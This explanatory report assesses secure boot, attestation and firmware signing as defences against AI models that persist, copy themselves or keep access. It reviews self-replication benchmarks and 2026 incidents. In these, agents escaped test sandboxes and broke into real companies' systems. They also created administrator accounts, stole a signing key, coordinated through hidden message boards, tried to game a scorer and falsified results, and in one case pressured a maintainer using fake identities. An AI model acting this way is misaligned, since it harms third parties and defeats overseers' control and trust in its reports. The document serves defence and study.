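# Secure boot, attestation and firmware signing as defences against AI systems that try to persist

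## The parts of a server and the three ways a model could persist

Secure boot, attestation and firmware signing are methods for controlling, or proving, which software a computer runs. Under secure boot, each stage of a machine's start-up runs the next stage only if it accepts that stage's digital signature. In attestation, hardware produces a signed report of what a machine has loaded, and another machine can check the report. Under firmware signing, a chip installs an update to its built-in software only if it accepts the update's signature. All three depend on a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or fixed code that every later check relies on.

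Engineers designed these mechanisms to defend against human intruders and tampered equipment. More recently, people who secure AI companies have begun to treat the AI models themselves as possible intruders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists models that "may attempt to sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves" as a distinct form of insider threat. It is a preliminary draft that a non-profit task force wrote with security staff from the leading AI laboratories. The draft has no measures aimed specifically at such models, but Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against hostile states to protect against much of what the models might do.

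How far that expectation holds for trusted start-up depends on what a model would have to do to persist and on whose computer it would do this. Knowing how a server is built makes both easier to understand.

### From silicon to accounts

When a typical modern server powers on, it first runs code that the chip maker has fixed in the silicon, which nobody can change after manufacture. This code does very little beyond starting the next piece of software.

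Firmware is software that is stored in a chip on the machine and runs before or beneath the operating system. It sits in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Many parts of a server have their own firmware. The main start-up firmware, usually of a type known as UEFI, starts the processor and memory and looks for an operating system. The management controller, a small separate computer on the server's board, has its own firmware and can restart, reconfigure and update the server remotely. Network cards, disk controllers and accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic for large AI models, also have their own firmware. Because these parts come from different makers, a single machine may need several independent roots of trust, according to TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks*.

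The firmware hands over to a bootloader, a short program that finds the operating system and starts it. The core of the operating system is the kernel, which divides memory, files and devices among the programs that need them. Cloud companies often add a hypervisor, which splits one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Above the kernel there may be containers, which package each application with the files it needs and keep it apart from the others, though they all share one kernel. The top layer is the applications, such as databases, web servers and the programs that run AI models.

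The top layer consists of the accounts, passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys that determine who may log in to a server and what they may do there. Large organisations usually keep the records behind these on separate identity systems that serve many machines, so much of this layer is outside the server itself.

Tampered firmware can undermine the kernel that starts after it, and a compromised kernel can give false information to every application. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft that NIST finalised in 2022, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2021) observed that attackers had been targeting lower layers of the stack as defenders got better at protecting the software above. They also noted that an attacker who can exploit the firmware can probably get round any defences placed there in the same way.

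An AI model sits near the top. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file. In Safetensors, a common format for such files, the file has a short header followed by raw numbers and contains no executable content, according to PyTorch, which develops a widely used machine-learning library. Other software loads the numbers into an accelerator and does the multiplication. A further layer of software, called the harness, lets the model use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. When a model types a command or copies a file, it uses the same programs a human administrator would, and their makers have often signed them properly. A model can therefore misbehave badly even when every program on the machine is genuine and unaltered.

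### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. With a good hash function, it is also computationally infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. To check whether firmware has changed, a machine can compute its hash and compare it with a stored value. Engineers call this measuring the firmware.

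A hash alone cannot verify software that is new to the machine, such as next month's update, so manufacturers use key pairs. A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner combines the private key with a program's hash to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the private key's owner and that the program has not changed since. Many servers have a chip for keeping private keys safe, called the trusted platform module (TPM). According to Bartock and colleagues, the TPM uses its private keys internally, so software elsewhere on the machine never handles them.

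A signature establishes only who signed a program and that its bytes have not changed since. It does not show whether the program has flaws or how someone will use it later.

Signatures let each layer check the next. The firmware checks the bootloader, the bootloader checks the kernel, and the kernel can go on to check applications. Bartock and colleagues call this a chain of trust, and note that operators can extend it to individual files, directories and attached devices. An operator could therefore in principle include a file of model weights. The chain has to start with something that no earlier layer checks. This is the root of trust, and NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry includes a definition of it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted".

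The root of trust is the lowest layer, so nothing beneath it can check it. *RoT*, from the chip-security company PUFsecurity, quotes the definition used by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the TPM standard. Under that definition, a root of trust is a component that everyone must rely on to behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected" by attestation or observation. If the root reports a false measurement, every later comparison uses the false figure.

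*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a newer draft from the same NIST series, separates "trusted" from "trustworthy". An element is trusted if something else relies on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Every root of trust is trusted by definition, but whether it is trustworthy depends on how well it was built. Designers therefore try to keep roots small, so that there is less code to get wrong, and prefer to put them in unchangeable hardware. Bartock and colleagues warned in 2021 that an attacker can fairly easily overwrite a root that consists only of firmware.

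The root of trust can confirm that code matches a list or bears an accepted signature, but not that the code is harmless. Somebody has to draw up the list and choose the signers, and the root enforces that person's policy even if it is unwise. Some descriptions overstate what the root can do. The Trusted Computing Group's introduction for newcomers, *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, says that a device begins to start up only once the root has confirmed that no malicious code is present.

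### Three meanings of persistence

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines persistence as whatever lets an intruder keep access to a system through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. (AI developers also use "persistent" in a different sense, for a model that works doggedly at a long task.) The catalogue's definition fits a human intruder who wants to stay in a system, but a model could also leave and keep running somewhere else. This section separates three cases because they use different layers.

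**A copy of the weights runs elsewhere.** Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Self-replication means that it sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on a further machine. *CloakLM* (2026), which concerns theft by people, describes trained weights as a compact, executable form of everything the developer spent on training, and notes that whoever takes them can reuse or serve the model at negligible marginal cost. "Executable" is loose, because weights need other software to run, but the point about cost holds, and it would also hold if the model had done the copying.

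On the machine it leaves, the model needs permission to read the weights, or a way to get it, and a way to send them out. On the machine where it arrives, it needs enough accelerators and memory, plus standard software for running models. These requirements involve the application layer, accounts and keys. Once the copy is running, wiping the original server has no effect on it.

**Hidden code survives on one machine.** What the code can survive depends on how deep it sits. A program that an intruder adds to the operating system's start-up list will survive a restart, but it will normally disappear when an administrator wipes the disk and installs a fresh system. A bootkit runs during start-up, before the operating system's own defences, so it may be able to interfere with them. A firmware implant sits deepest. It is malicious code in a chip that reinstalling the operating system does not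 touch. Bartock and colleagues wrote in 2021 that attacks at this level were still rare but increasing, and that they could be devastating for cloud companies, which often have to rebuild or replace the affected servers one at a time over weeks.

The chip that holds a server's start-up firmware typically stores tens of megabytes. That is too little for a frontier model, since the weights of a large model can run to hundreds of gigabytes. But the chip could hold a small program, which might reopen a connection or fetch the model again from another place.

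**Access survives.** An intruder may leave nothing unusual on the machine and still be able to return. MITRE ATT&CK lists extra credentials on a cloud account, additional login keys, new user accounts and changed permissions as ways to do this, and notes that an intruder with a new account may not need to keep a remote-access tool on the system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment could generate new administrator credentials at any time, so, according to OpenAI, they did not need a persistent implant. Reinfection also belongs in this category. If administrators clean a machine completely but put it back on the network with the same unpatched flaw, an intruder that still knows about the flaw can use it to get back in.

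This kind of persistence needs only the top layer, or an unpatched vulnerability in an application. The login program may be genuine and validly signed, and the key used to log in may also be valid.

### Whose computer, and whose policy

Since a root of trust enforces somebody's policy, it matters a good deal whose machine the model is on.

In its own data centre, a developer can choose the hardware, hold the signing keys and refuse anything it has not approved. Thiergart and colleagues propose something close to the strictest version of this control. Their network would have no outside connections and would contain weight enclaves, which are isolated segments that hold the weights and only the software needed to use them. All code, including the code on the accelerators, would have to be tested and signed before it could run in an enclave. AI models would conduct research experiments in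 confined environments outside the enclaves. The plan is for 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues say that some of it departs a long way from current practice.

They also have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research, where models would presumably write much of the code submitted for signing. An outsider who wants to run something in an enclave has to defeat the signing process, whereas a model inside the laboratory might only have to submit its code to that process. Security would then depend heavily on how well the submitted code is tested.

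The developer does not control the boot policy on a hacked third party's servers, and the third party may never have thought about it. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains that most devices ship with Microsoft's default Secure Boot settings. These block unsigned and unknown boot software, but the NSA describes them as fairly open, which lets many mainstream operating systems start. Organisations can tighten the settings, although the agency concedes that a customised policy can be hard to configure and maintain. The typical victim is therefore likely to be enforcing a general-purpose list of acceptable boot software that was not written with AI models in mind.

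The manufacturer of a bought machine sets its initial boot policy. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance* (2025) is addressed to manufacturers, who create and manage the keys at the factory. After the sale, the owner can generally change which boot software the machine accepts. This is normally desirable, because the mechanism is supposed to protect the owner. But the root of trust will also enforce the policy of an owner who has stolen a model, or whom a model has persuaded to host it.

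When a customer rents a server, the cloud company controls the hardware, the firmware and usually the hypervisor, while the customer chooses what to run on top of them. Bartock and colleagues wrote in 2021 mainly about the customer's loss of visibility into the platform and control over it. Their 2026 draft describes a remedy called a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory is meant to be unreadable to the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A customer can keep a model hidden from the cloud company by sending it to the rented server encrypted and releasing the key only after attestation shows that such an environment is in place.

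The arrangement in the draft is meant for honest customers with valuable models to protect, but it doesn't obviously depend on their honesty. If an escaped model rented the server, directly or through an accomplice, the same isolation would prevent the cloud company from inspecting it, and no one else would be in a position to do so. The company could still switch the machine off, but it would need some other reason to be suspicious.

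If renting and buying count as one setting, there are three settings and three kinds of persistence, which makes nine combinations. This section asks in which of them a root of trust could stop the model. "Stopping" can mean that a machine refuses to start altered code, that a key server withholds the key to the weights, or merely that an attestation report alerts an administrator to a change. In each combination, it matters whether the model has to alter or load anything that the checks examine, and whether the person who sets the policy would want it refused.

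## What AI systems have done when they copied themselves or kept access

Public evidence on AI models and persistence comes partly from controlled experiments, in which researchers ask models to copy themselves and see whether they can. Most of these experiments concern copies of weights running elsewhere. The rest of the evidence comes from incidents in 2026, when several models broke into real computer systems during security tests that should have been harmless. These incidents mostly concern lasting access, which some models kept for days.

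### Copying in controlled tests

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) is an early measurement of self-replication from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It divides the ability into four parts: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping the copy running for a long time. The team wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models of the day on them.

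The best of the five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached the benchmark's threshold in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when only the hardest version of each counted. The threshold was a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a fairly low bar. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time will clear it, because its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.93^10, or about 48%. The threshold makes sense if a model can retry unnoticed, but less so if its first failure alerts an administrator, because it may not get nine more attempts.

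The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread by themselves and get weights out past simple security. They had trouble passing companies' identity checks on new customers and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five was a credible self-replication threat yet, but that the ability could soon emerge. Although the scores are now mainly of historical interest, the four-part division is still useful because a root of trust does not affect whether a model can get money or open an account with a cloud company. It could matter for the other three parts if the weights are encrypted for approved machines only, or if the destination refuses software that its owner has not approved.

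Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) describes agents that broke into another machine on a network and started a working copy of a model there, all in a single run. The copy had the same harness and instructions as the agent that made it. The researchers had given the target machines four kinds of security flaws.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both companies keep their weights private, so these agents copied the weights of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, instead of their own. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 6 to 19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33% on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. At two bytes per weight, the smaller model's 27 billion weights take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits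 in the memory of the larger version of the A100.

A successful copy could attack another machine and copy itself again. The 81% figure doesn't apply to such a chain, because Opus 4.6 leaves behind a Qwen model, which has to attack the next machine with its own abilities. At a 33% success rate per target, a copy needs about three targets on average to produce one successor. The number of copies grows if each can try more targets than that before somebody shuts it down, and otherwise it shrinks.

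The targets were easy. Each had a planted way in and could run a large model. Many real servers have flaws in their web applications, but far fewer of those also have an idle data-centre GPU. Qwen's weights are public, so no agent had to get them out of a guarded store. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can set up a copy on a poorly defended machine, but it did not test whether they could steal a frontier developer's weights. A success also shows only that a copy was running, not that the agent could keep it running for long, which had been the weak point in 2025.

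None of these steps requires changing the firmware, bootloader or kernel, so the machine would pass its usual checks at the next start-up. An owner could extend the checks to applications and approve only a short list, but on a server with suitable GPUs that list probably already includes legitimate software for running models.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The most serious public case began in July 2026, during a routine OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The evaluation used a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym, in an environment that OpenAI meant to keep separate from the internet. According to OpenAI, agents reached the public internet from 8 July onwards. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets,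 downloaded four private code repositories and obtained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that software manages as a unit. They went from initial access to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to keep going at long tasks and to collaborate with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, with reduced safeguards. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.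 About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and neither OpenAI nor METR attributes the attack to a wish to survive. OpenAI says the agents were cheating because they suspected that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their exercises. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other. But METR's investigators think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap.

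METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to crash their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, at least in these models on this task.

### What the agents left behind, by layer

The agents still kept access through interruptions, mostly by relying on accounts and keys in the top layer. On 26 June, before the Hugging Face attack, agents gained administrator rights over the package server, a machine in OpenAI's research network from which agents could install software. OpenAI reports that they used these rights to create two administrator accounts. In July they obtained access tokens valid for a year. In its cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. At Hugging Face, agents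 collected working credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's messaging system. They also enrolled an outside machine in the company's private network.

Start-up checks are irrelevant to most of this, with the partial exception of the enrolled machine. If Hugging Face's network had admitted only devices that could prove through attestation that they were approved, a stolen credential should not have been enough to add a new device.

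Applications are the layer below accounts. Between 26 June and 4 July, agents installed plug-ins on the package server that gave them what OpenAI calls "persistent application-level control". At Hugging Face, an agent set up a small control program that let agents keep sending instructions to the workers. A start-up check that ends at the kernel would not examine the plug-ins or the control program. Reinstalling the application normally removes such additions, unless someone restores them from a backup.

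Agents also replaced a stored copy of a trusted container image, the packaged file from which new containers start, with their own version. A container that later started from this file would have run the agents' code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. This is the incident's clearest case for checking signatures. An image's name doesn't guarantee its contents, but the substitute should have been rejected if each machine had checked for the publisher's signature before starting a container. Ordinary secure boot finishes before containers start, so an operator would have had to extend the chain of trust to container images to get this protection.

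The operating system is the deepest layer that agents reached in OpenAI's account. On 19 July, agents took full control of the operating system on a machine underneath the package server, then gained administrator rights over the cluster. Responders later shut down six groups of containers that models had created.

The notes that agents left for each other are harder to classify. They stayed in the package server's shared storage after the agents that wrote them were gone. METR describes an agent with little budget left passing its findings to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger budget. The newcomer went on to direct much of the other agents' work. Notes also helped agents through restarts. Their containers occasionally reset, which also returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, and some agents apparently began to keep backups in the shared storage. One found messages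 that it had written but could not remember sending. Because a note is only data until an agent reads it, a mechanism that checks which programs a machine runs would not flag it, and even a careful administrator might not recognise it as a foothold.

The agents' most durable means of access was a cryptographic key that the package server used to sign administrators' credentials. They copied it on 13 July. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found the key material among files that the earlier agents had left in storage. They used it to make a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. OpenAI was referring to this episode when it said that the agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target". The target was OpenAI's own package server, not Hugging Face.

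OpenAI mentions no clean-up of the server between 13 and 19 July, so the key outlasted the agents that stole it but did not have to survive an attempt to remove them. It probably could have survived one, because OpenAI found that agents had also sent the key to an outside site, and wiping the server would not have deleted that copy. Replacing the key solves this, because the server then no longer accepts anything signed with the old one.

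Trusted hardware might have helped here. If the signing key had been stored in a chip such as a TPM, which does not release its private keys, agents controlling the server on 13 July could perhaps still have used the chip to sign credentials for themselves. But they could not have extracted the key and left it for others. This would have blocked only one route, since agents in a separate run broke into the same environment by other means on 19 July.

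### Two clean-ups

OpenAI had already cleaned the package server once. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to the evaluation but decided they did not need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down. Investigators then found the unauthorised account and the plug-ins, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new server with the known weaknesses blocked. According to METR, which relied on OpenAI's account, the switch to the new server erased all the messages the agents had left.

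The new server went into service early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations the next day. An agent reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild according to OpenAI's timeline. That afternoon, agents were leaving each other messages in the new server's storage.

There is no sign that anything on the old server survived, though the episode resembles the reinfection of a cleaned machine. OpenAI had started the agents itself, and they found other weaknesses. The model did carry over, and the habit of improvising ways to communicate was probably in its weights. OpenAI notes that the agents which devised the new message system had gone through training during the weeks when the earlier one existed. When it reviewed the training records, it found that improvised communication between agents had sometimes earned rewards,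 and that the more serious forms became much more common as training went on.

How much this mattered is uncertain. The agents faced the same kind of impossible exercises with the same few tools, and might have had the idea again without help from their training. METR found that the agent that founded the main message board on 8 July first used the storage for messages about seven hours after noticing that it could write to it. The agent did not know that others had set up a board elsewhere on the server earlier that day. This looks more like rediscovery than recall, although a model can be quick to rediscover things that its training has rewarded.

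Either way, an attestation report could have been accurate in every detail and still given no warning, because the server was newly built, its software was presumably genuine, and the weights were the ones OpenAI intended to test.

The second clean-up, which began on 19 July, dealt with the agents as well as the machines. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, began rebuilding the cluster with its database and storage, and removed the package server from that research environment. By 23 July it had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. To switch off a model, a developer has to know where all the copies are, including those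 the developer made, and on 29 July OpenAI still had to shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

Hugging Face had an easier job. A large share of the agents stopped simultaneously early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. METR could see the remaining agents finding that their stolen keys no longer worked.

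As far as the two accounts show, the models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the outside machines ran only the models' tools and scripts. This is why stopping the evaluation worked.

OpenAI's plan for preventing a recurrence focuses on stricter network isolation, running untrusted code in separate virtual machines, monitoring the models' reasoning and being able to halt evaluations quickly. It does not include secure boot or attestation. These priorities are reasonable, since the intrusion's known footholds were all in the operating system or above it.

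### Firmware and weights

OpenAI reports no changes to firmware or bootloaders, and no agent copying model weights. It says the agents took source code, private datasets, internal data and credentials. The largest file whose size it gives is a private dataset of 731 megabytes. The weights of a large model can be several hundred times bigger, so moving them would probably have been more conspicuous.

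OpenAI does not mention examining any firmware, so the lack of a report of firmware tampering is weaker evidence than a negative test would be. Reinstalling a compromised machine would not remove a firmware implant. However, the machine that agents took over on 19 July belonged to a managed cloud service, where a customer's operating system usually has no direct access to the physical server's firmware, so the agents may have been able to reach little of it.

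METR does not report a firmware change or the copying of weights either, but this is weak evidence that neither happened. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise and everything after 13 July, including 19 July, when agents got their deepest access to OpenAI's own systems. In about 7% of the transcripts METR did have, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own actions, in what appeared to be small trials. There was so much material that METR had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of it, and METR's investigators say they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

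The agents did not steal model weights, most likely because they had no use for them. They wanted to score well on exercises that OpenAI was already running them on, with its own accelerators, so a second copy in another data centre would not have helped. Neither account describes an agent trying to take the weights, so the incident is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's weights were protected against an agent that wanted them. It is better evidence about how much access such an agent might have started with. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets (stored passwords, keys and similar items) from the service where OpenAI's research environment kept them.

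### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and identifies three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so it was available. Claude then used credentials from one of those systems to get further into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of the three incidents.

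The incidents are still relevant to persistence because an intruder that nobody has noticed can keep its access without hiding code or surviving a clean-up. The earliest incident dated from April, and when Anthropic contacted the organisations in late July, the two it could reach had not detected anything.

In a later and much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found the same three incidents and a fourth from January 2026. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it now judges its models more harshly. It thinks they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing their task. Each run involved a single instance of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents, so these runs had no equivalent of the message board that linked OpenAI's agents.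 It also found no attempt to conceal evidence.

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told its Claude Mythos Preview model to try to escape a restricted environment. The model succeeded, sent a message to the researcher in charge and published details online of what it had done. This is evidence that the model was able to escape, but it is little evidence of what the model would do without the instruction.

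AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the British institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped, and it stopped every run within an hour of its security alert. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise and giving instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found the messages and followed the instructions. As in the OpenAI case, accounts and notes lasted from one run to the next, this time on a public website that AISI did not control.

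The most serious of the 19 actions was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. If the maintainer had accepted the change, later signature checks would not have caught it, because the code would have become part of the project's next release, and if the project signs its releases, the signature would have been valid.

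## Secure boot: checking signatures before the operating system starts

Most PCs and servers use a standard version of secure boot called UEFI Secure Boot. According to Microsoft (2025), it first appeared with Windows 8 as a defence against bootkits, then an emerging threat. If an AI model tries to persist, UEFI Secure Boot mainly affects its attempts to hide code on one machine, and only code that runs during start-up.

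### The keys and the lists

The keys form a hierarchy. The platform key is at the top and usually belongs to the hardware manufacturer. Its holder can transfer control of the machine and approve key exchange keys. Anyone with a key exchange key can change two lists in the firmware. The allowed list, db, contains the signers and programs that the firmware accepts. The revocation list, dbx, contains those it must refuse even if db would allow them. Microsoft normally has a key exchange key and issues the updates to dbx. The manufacturer may also have a key exchange key.

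An entry in db is normally a certificate, a file that links a public key to a named signer. One certificate admits everything its owner has signed or will sign. An entry in dbx is usually the hash of one program, so blocking a thousand programs admitted by one certificate usually takes a thousand entries.

Most manufacturers put Microsoft's certificates in db at the factory so that a new machine can start common operating systems. One certificate covers Microsoft's own start-up software. Another covers other developers' software, such as Linux, recovery tools and disk encryption. Developers who want a start-up program to work on ordinary machines submit it to Microsoft for signing, according to ESET, a Slovak security company. Microsoft therefore decides, in effect, what most of the world's PCs may run before the operating system.

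This would be awkward for Linux, because many organisations publish their own versions of it, each with its own bootloader. The solution is a small program called a shim, which Microsoft signs and which contains the Linux publisher's certificate. The firmware checks the shim against Microsoft's certificate. The shim then checks the main bootloader, usually GRUB 2, against the publisher's certificate, and GRUB 2 checks the kernel in the same way. The publisher can therefore release new kernels without asking Microsoft to sign them. An owner can also give the shim extra keys, known as machine owner keys, but when Secure Boot is on, this normally requires being physically present at the machine.

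All these checks are part of the firmware, so an attacker who could rewrite the firmware could remove them. Intel Boot Guard is a hardware check that runs earlier. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a hash into the machine's hardware, where nobody can change it. According to slides from Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, this hash identifies the manufacturer's signing keys. The manufacturer uses those keys to sign a policy that covers the first block of firmware. The check fails if that block has changed; otherwise, the block can run and check the rest.

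### One start-up with three programs

Suppose an administrator turns on a Linux server with the usual Microsoft certificates in db. The firmware passes its hardware check and finds a shim on the disk. It computes the shim's hash and finds neither the hash nor the signer in dbx. It then confirms that the shim's signature matches a certificate in db and runs the shim. The shim verifies and starts GRUB 2, which verifies and starts the kernel, and the kernel starts the server's ordinary services. Secure Boot makes no further checks until the next restart.

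Suppose an intruder with administrator rights has replaced the shim with its own bootloader, which has no signature and whose hash is not in db. The firmware records a security violation and refuses to run it. The same happens if the intruder changes a single byte of the genuine shim, because the signature no longer matches.

In a third case, the intruder installs a genuine eight-year-old bootloader with a known flaw. Its signature is still valid, because Microsoft signed it and nobody has altered it since, so only dbx can stop it. If an update has added the bootloader's hash to the server's dbx, the firmware will not run it. Otherwise, the firmware runs it, as its policy specifies, and the intruder may be able to exploit the flaw to start unsigned code.

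### Why revocation is the weak part

Fixing a flaw in a signed program doesn't invalidate the signature on the old version. Removing the old version from a machine doesn't help much, because an attacker can bring a copy. Each flawed program that Microsoft has signed is therefore a possible way into every machine that accepts Microsoft's signature, including machines that never used the program, until a dbx update blocking the program reaches them.

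Space for revocations is limited. The response to BootHole, a set of flaws in GRUB 2 that became public in 2020, added three certificates and 150 hashes to dbx and used about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that machines typically reserve for revocations, according to Red Hat engineers' calculations quoted by ESET. Three events of that size would nearly fill the space.

Developers have since added revocation by version number. Under the Linux scheme, SBAT, each program has a generation number, which its developers raise when they fix a security flaw. The shim won't load any program whose number is below a stored minimum, so a single number can block every older build. Microsoft introduced a similar scheme for the Windows boot manager in 2024. But a program can enforce such a minimum only if its developers built in the check, and shims older than version 15.3 have no SBAT check.

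Revocation can also stop a server from starting if the server receives the revocation for its current bootloader before it receives the replacement. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, advises administrators in *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* to update db first and dbx second, and to test the change before deploying it widely.

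Finally, the revocations have to reach the machines. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) compared the dbx that Microsoft distributes with the one on the website of the UEFI Forum, which publishes the standard. The Forum's version lacked some of Microsoft's entries, and manufacturers that relied on it left their machines open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months.

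### BlackLotus

ESET (2023) published the first analysis of BlackLotus, a bootkit that criminals had been selling on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. It was the first publicly known bootkit to get past UEFI Secure Boot, and it worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines. Once installed, it could turn off Windows' built-in antivirus and disk encryption. It took up only about 80 kilobytes and was designed mainly to download further software.

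The wrongly trusted programs were old Windows start-up files. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but more than a year later it had not revoked the flawed versions. ESET found few samples and concluded that few criminals were using the bootkit yet. But the problem affected all Windows devices with Secure Boot turned on, according to Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023). An attacker first needed administrator rights or physical access.

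The fix has been slow. Microsoft began in May 2023 by trying to list the vulnerable boot managers one by one. In April 2024 it switched to revoking the 2011 certificate behind all its older boot managers, once a machine has received a new certificate and boot manager. Administrators still have to turn this revocation on. Microsoft has said that it will eventually make the revocation compulsory, with at least six months' notice, but its guidance gives no date.

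The guidance also shows why Microsoft is cautious. The revocation cannot be undone while the owner continues to use Secure Boot, even by wiping the disk. Old recovery disks stop working. Some HP computers need new firmware first, and some virtual machines on VMware, a widely used hypervisor, fail to start afterwards. Microsoft advises organisations to test the change on one machine of each type before applying it more widely.

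Attackers have made use of the delay. In October 2026, Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) described a new bootkit that exploits the same 2022 flaw, four years after Microsoft fixed it. The attackers had already gained administrator access to diplomatic networks in Central Asia, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026). Owen (2026), in *What the BlackX bootkit means for patched Windows PCs*, relays Kaspersky's finding that every victim was running fully patched Windows. Kaspersky's software blocked the attack, according to Haberler's *Kaspersky, Orta Asya'daki diplomatik kuruluşları hedef alan BlackX'i tespit etti* (2026), a Turkish news report, so the damage may have been small.

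### Test keys and leaked keys

PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024, involved the platform key itself. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many manufacturers, had included test keys for them to use during development. Manufacturers were supposed to replace these keys before selling their devices, but many did not, even though some of the keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. Someone with the private half of such a key could approve a new key exchange key and use it to rewrite both db and dbx.

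According to Binarly's *PKFail*, hundreds of products used a test key from American Megatrends. The private half of one key had leaked, which put millions of devices at risk. Candid.Technology reports that Binarly found 22 untrusted keys across almost 900 device models, in firmware released between 2012 and 2024. More than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection contained an untrusted key.

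Binarly also let the public upload firmware for checking. Two months later, 791 of 10,095 images, or about 8%, had an untrusted key (Pagani, 2024, *PKfail Two Months Later*). People who were worried about their machines probably uploaded more than others, so this figure is at best a rough guide to how common such keys are. The affected equipment included enterprise servers, cash machines and voting machines.

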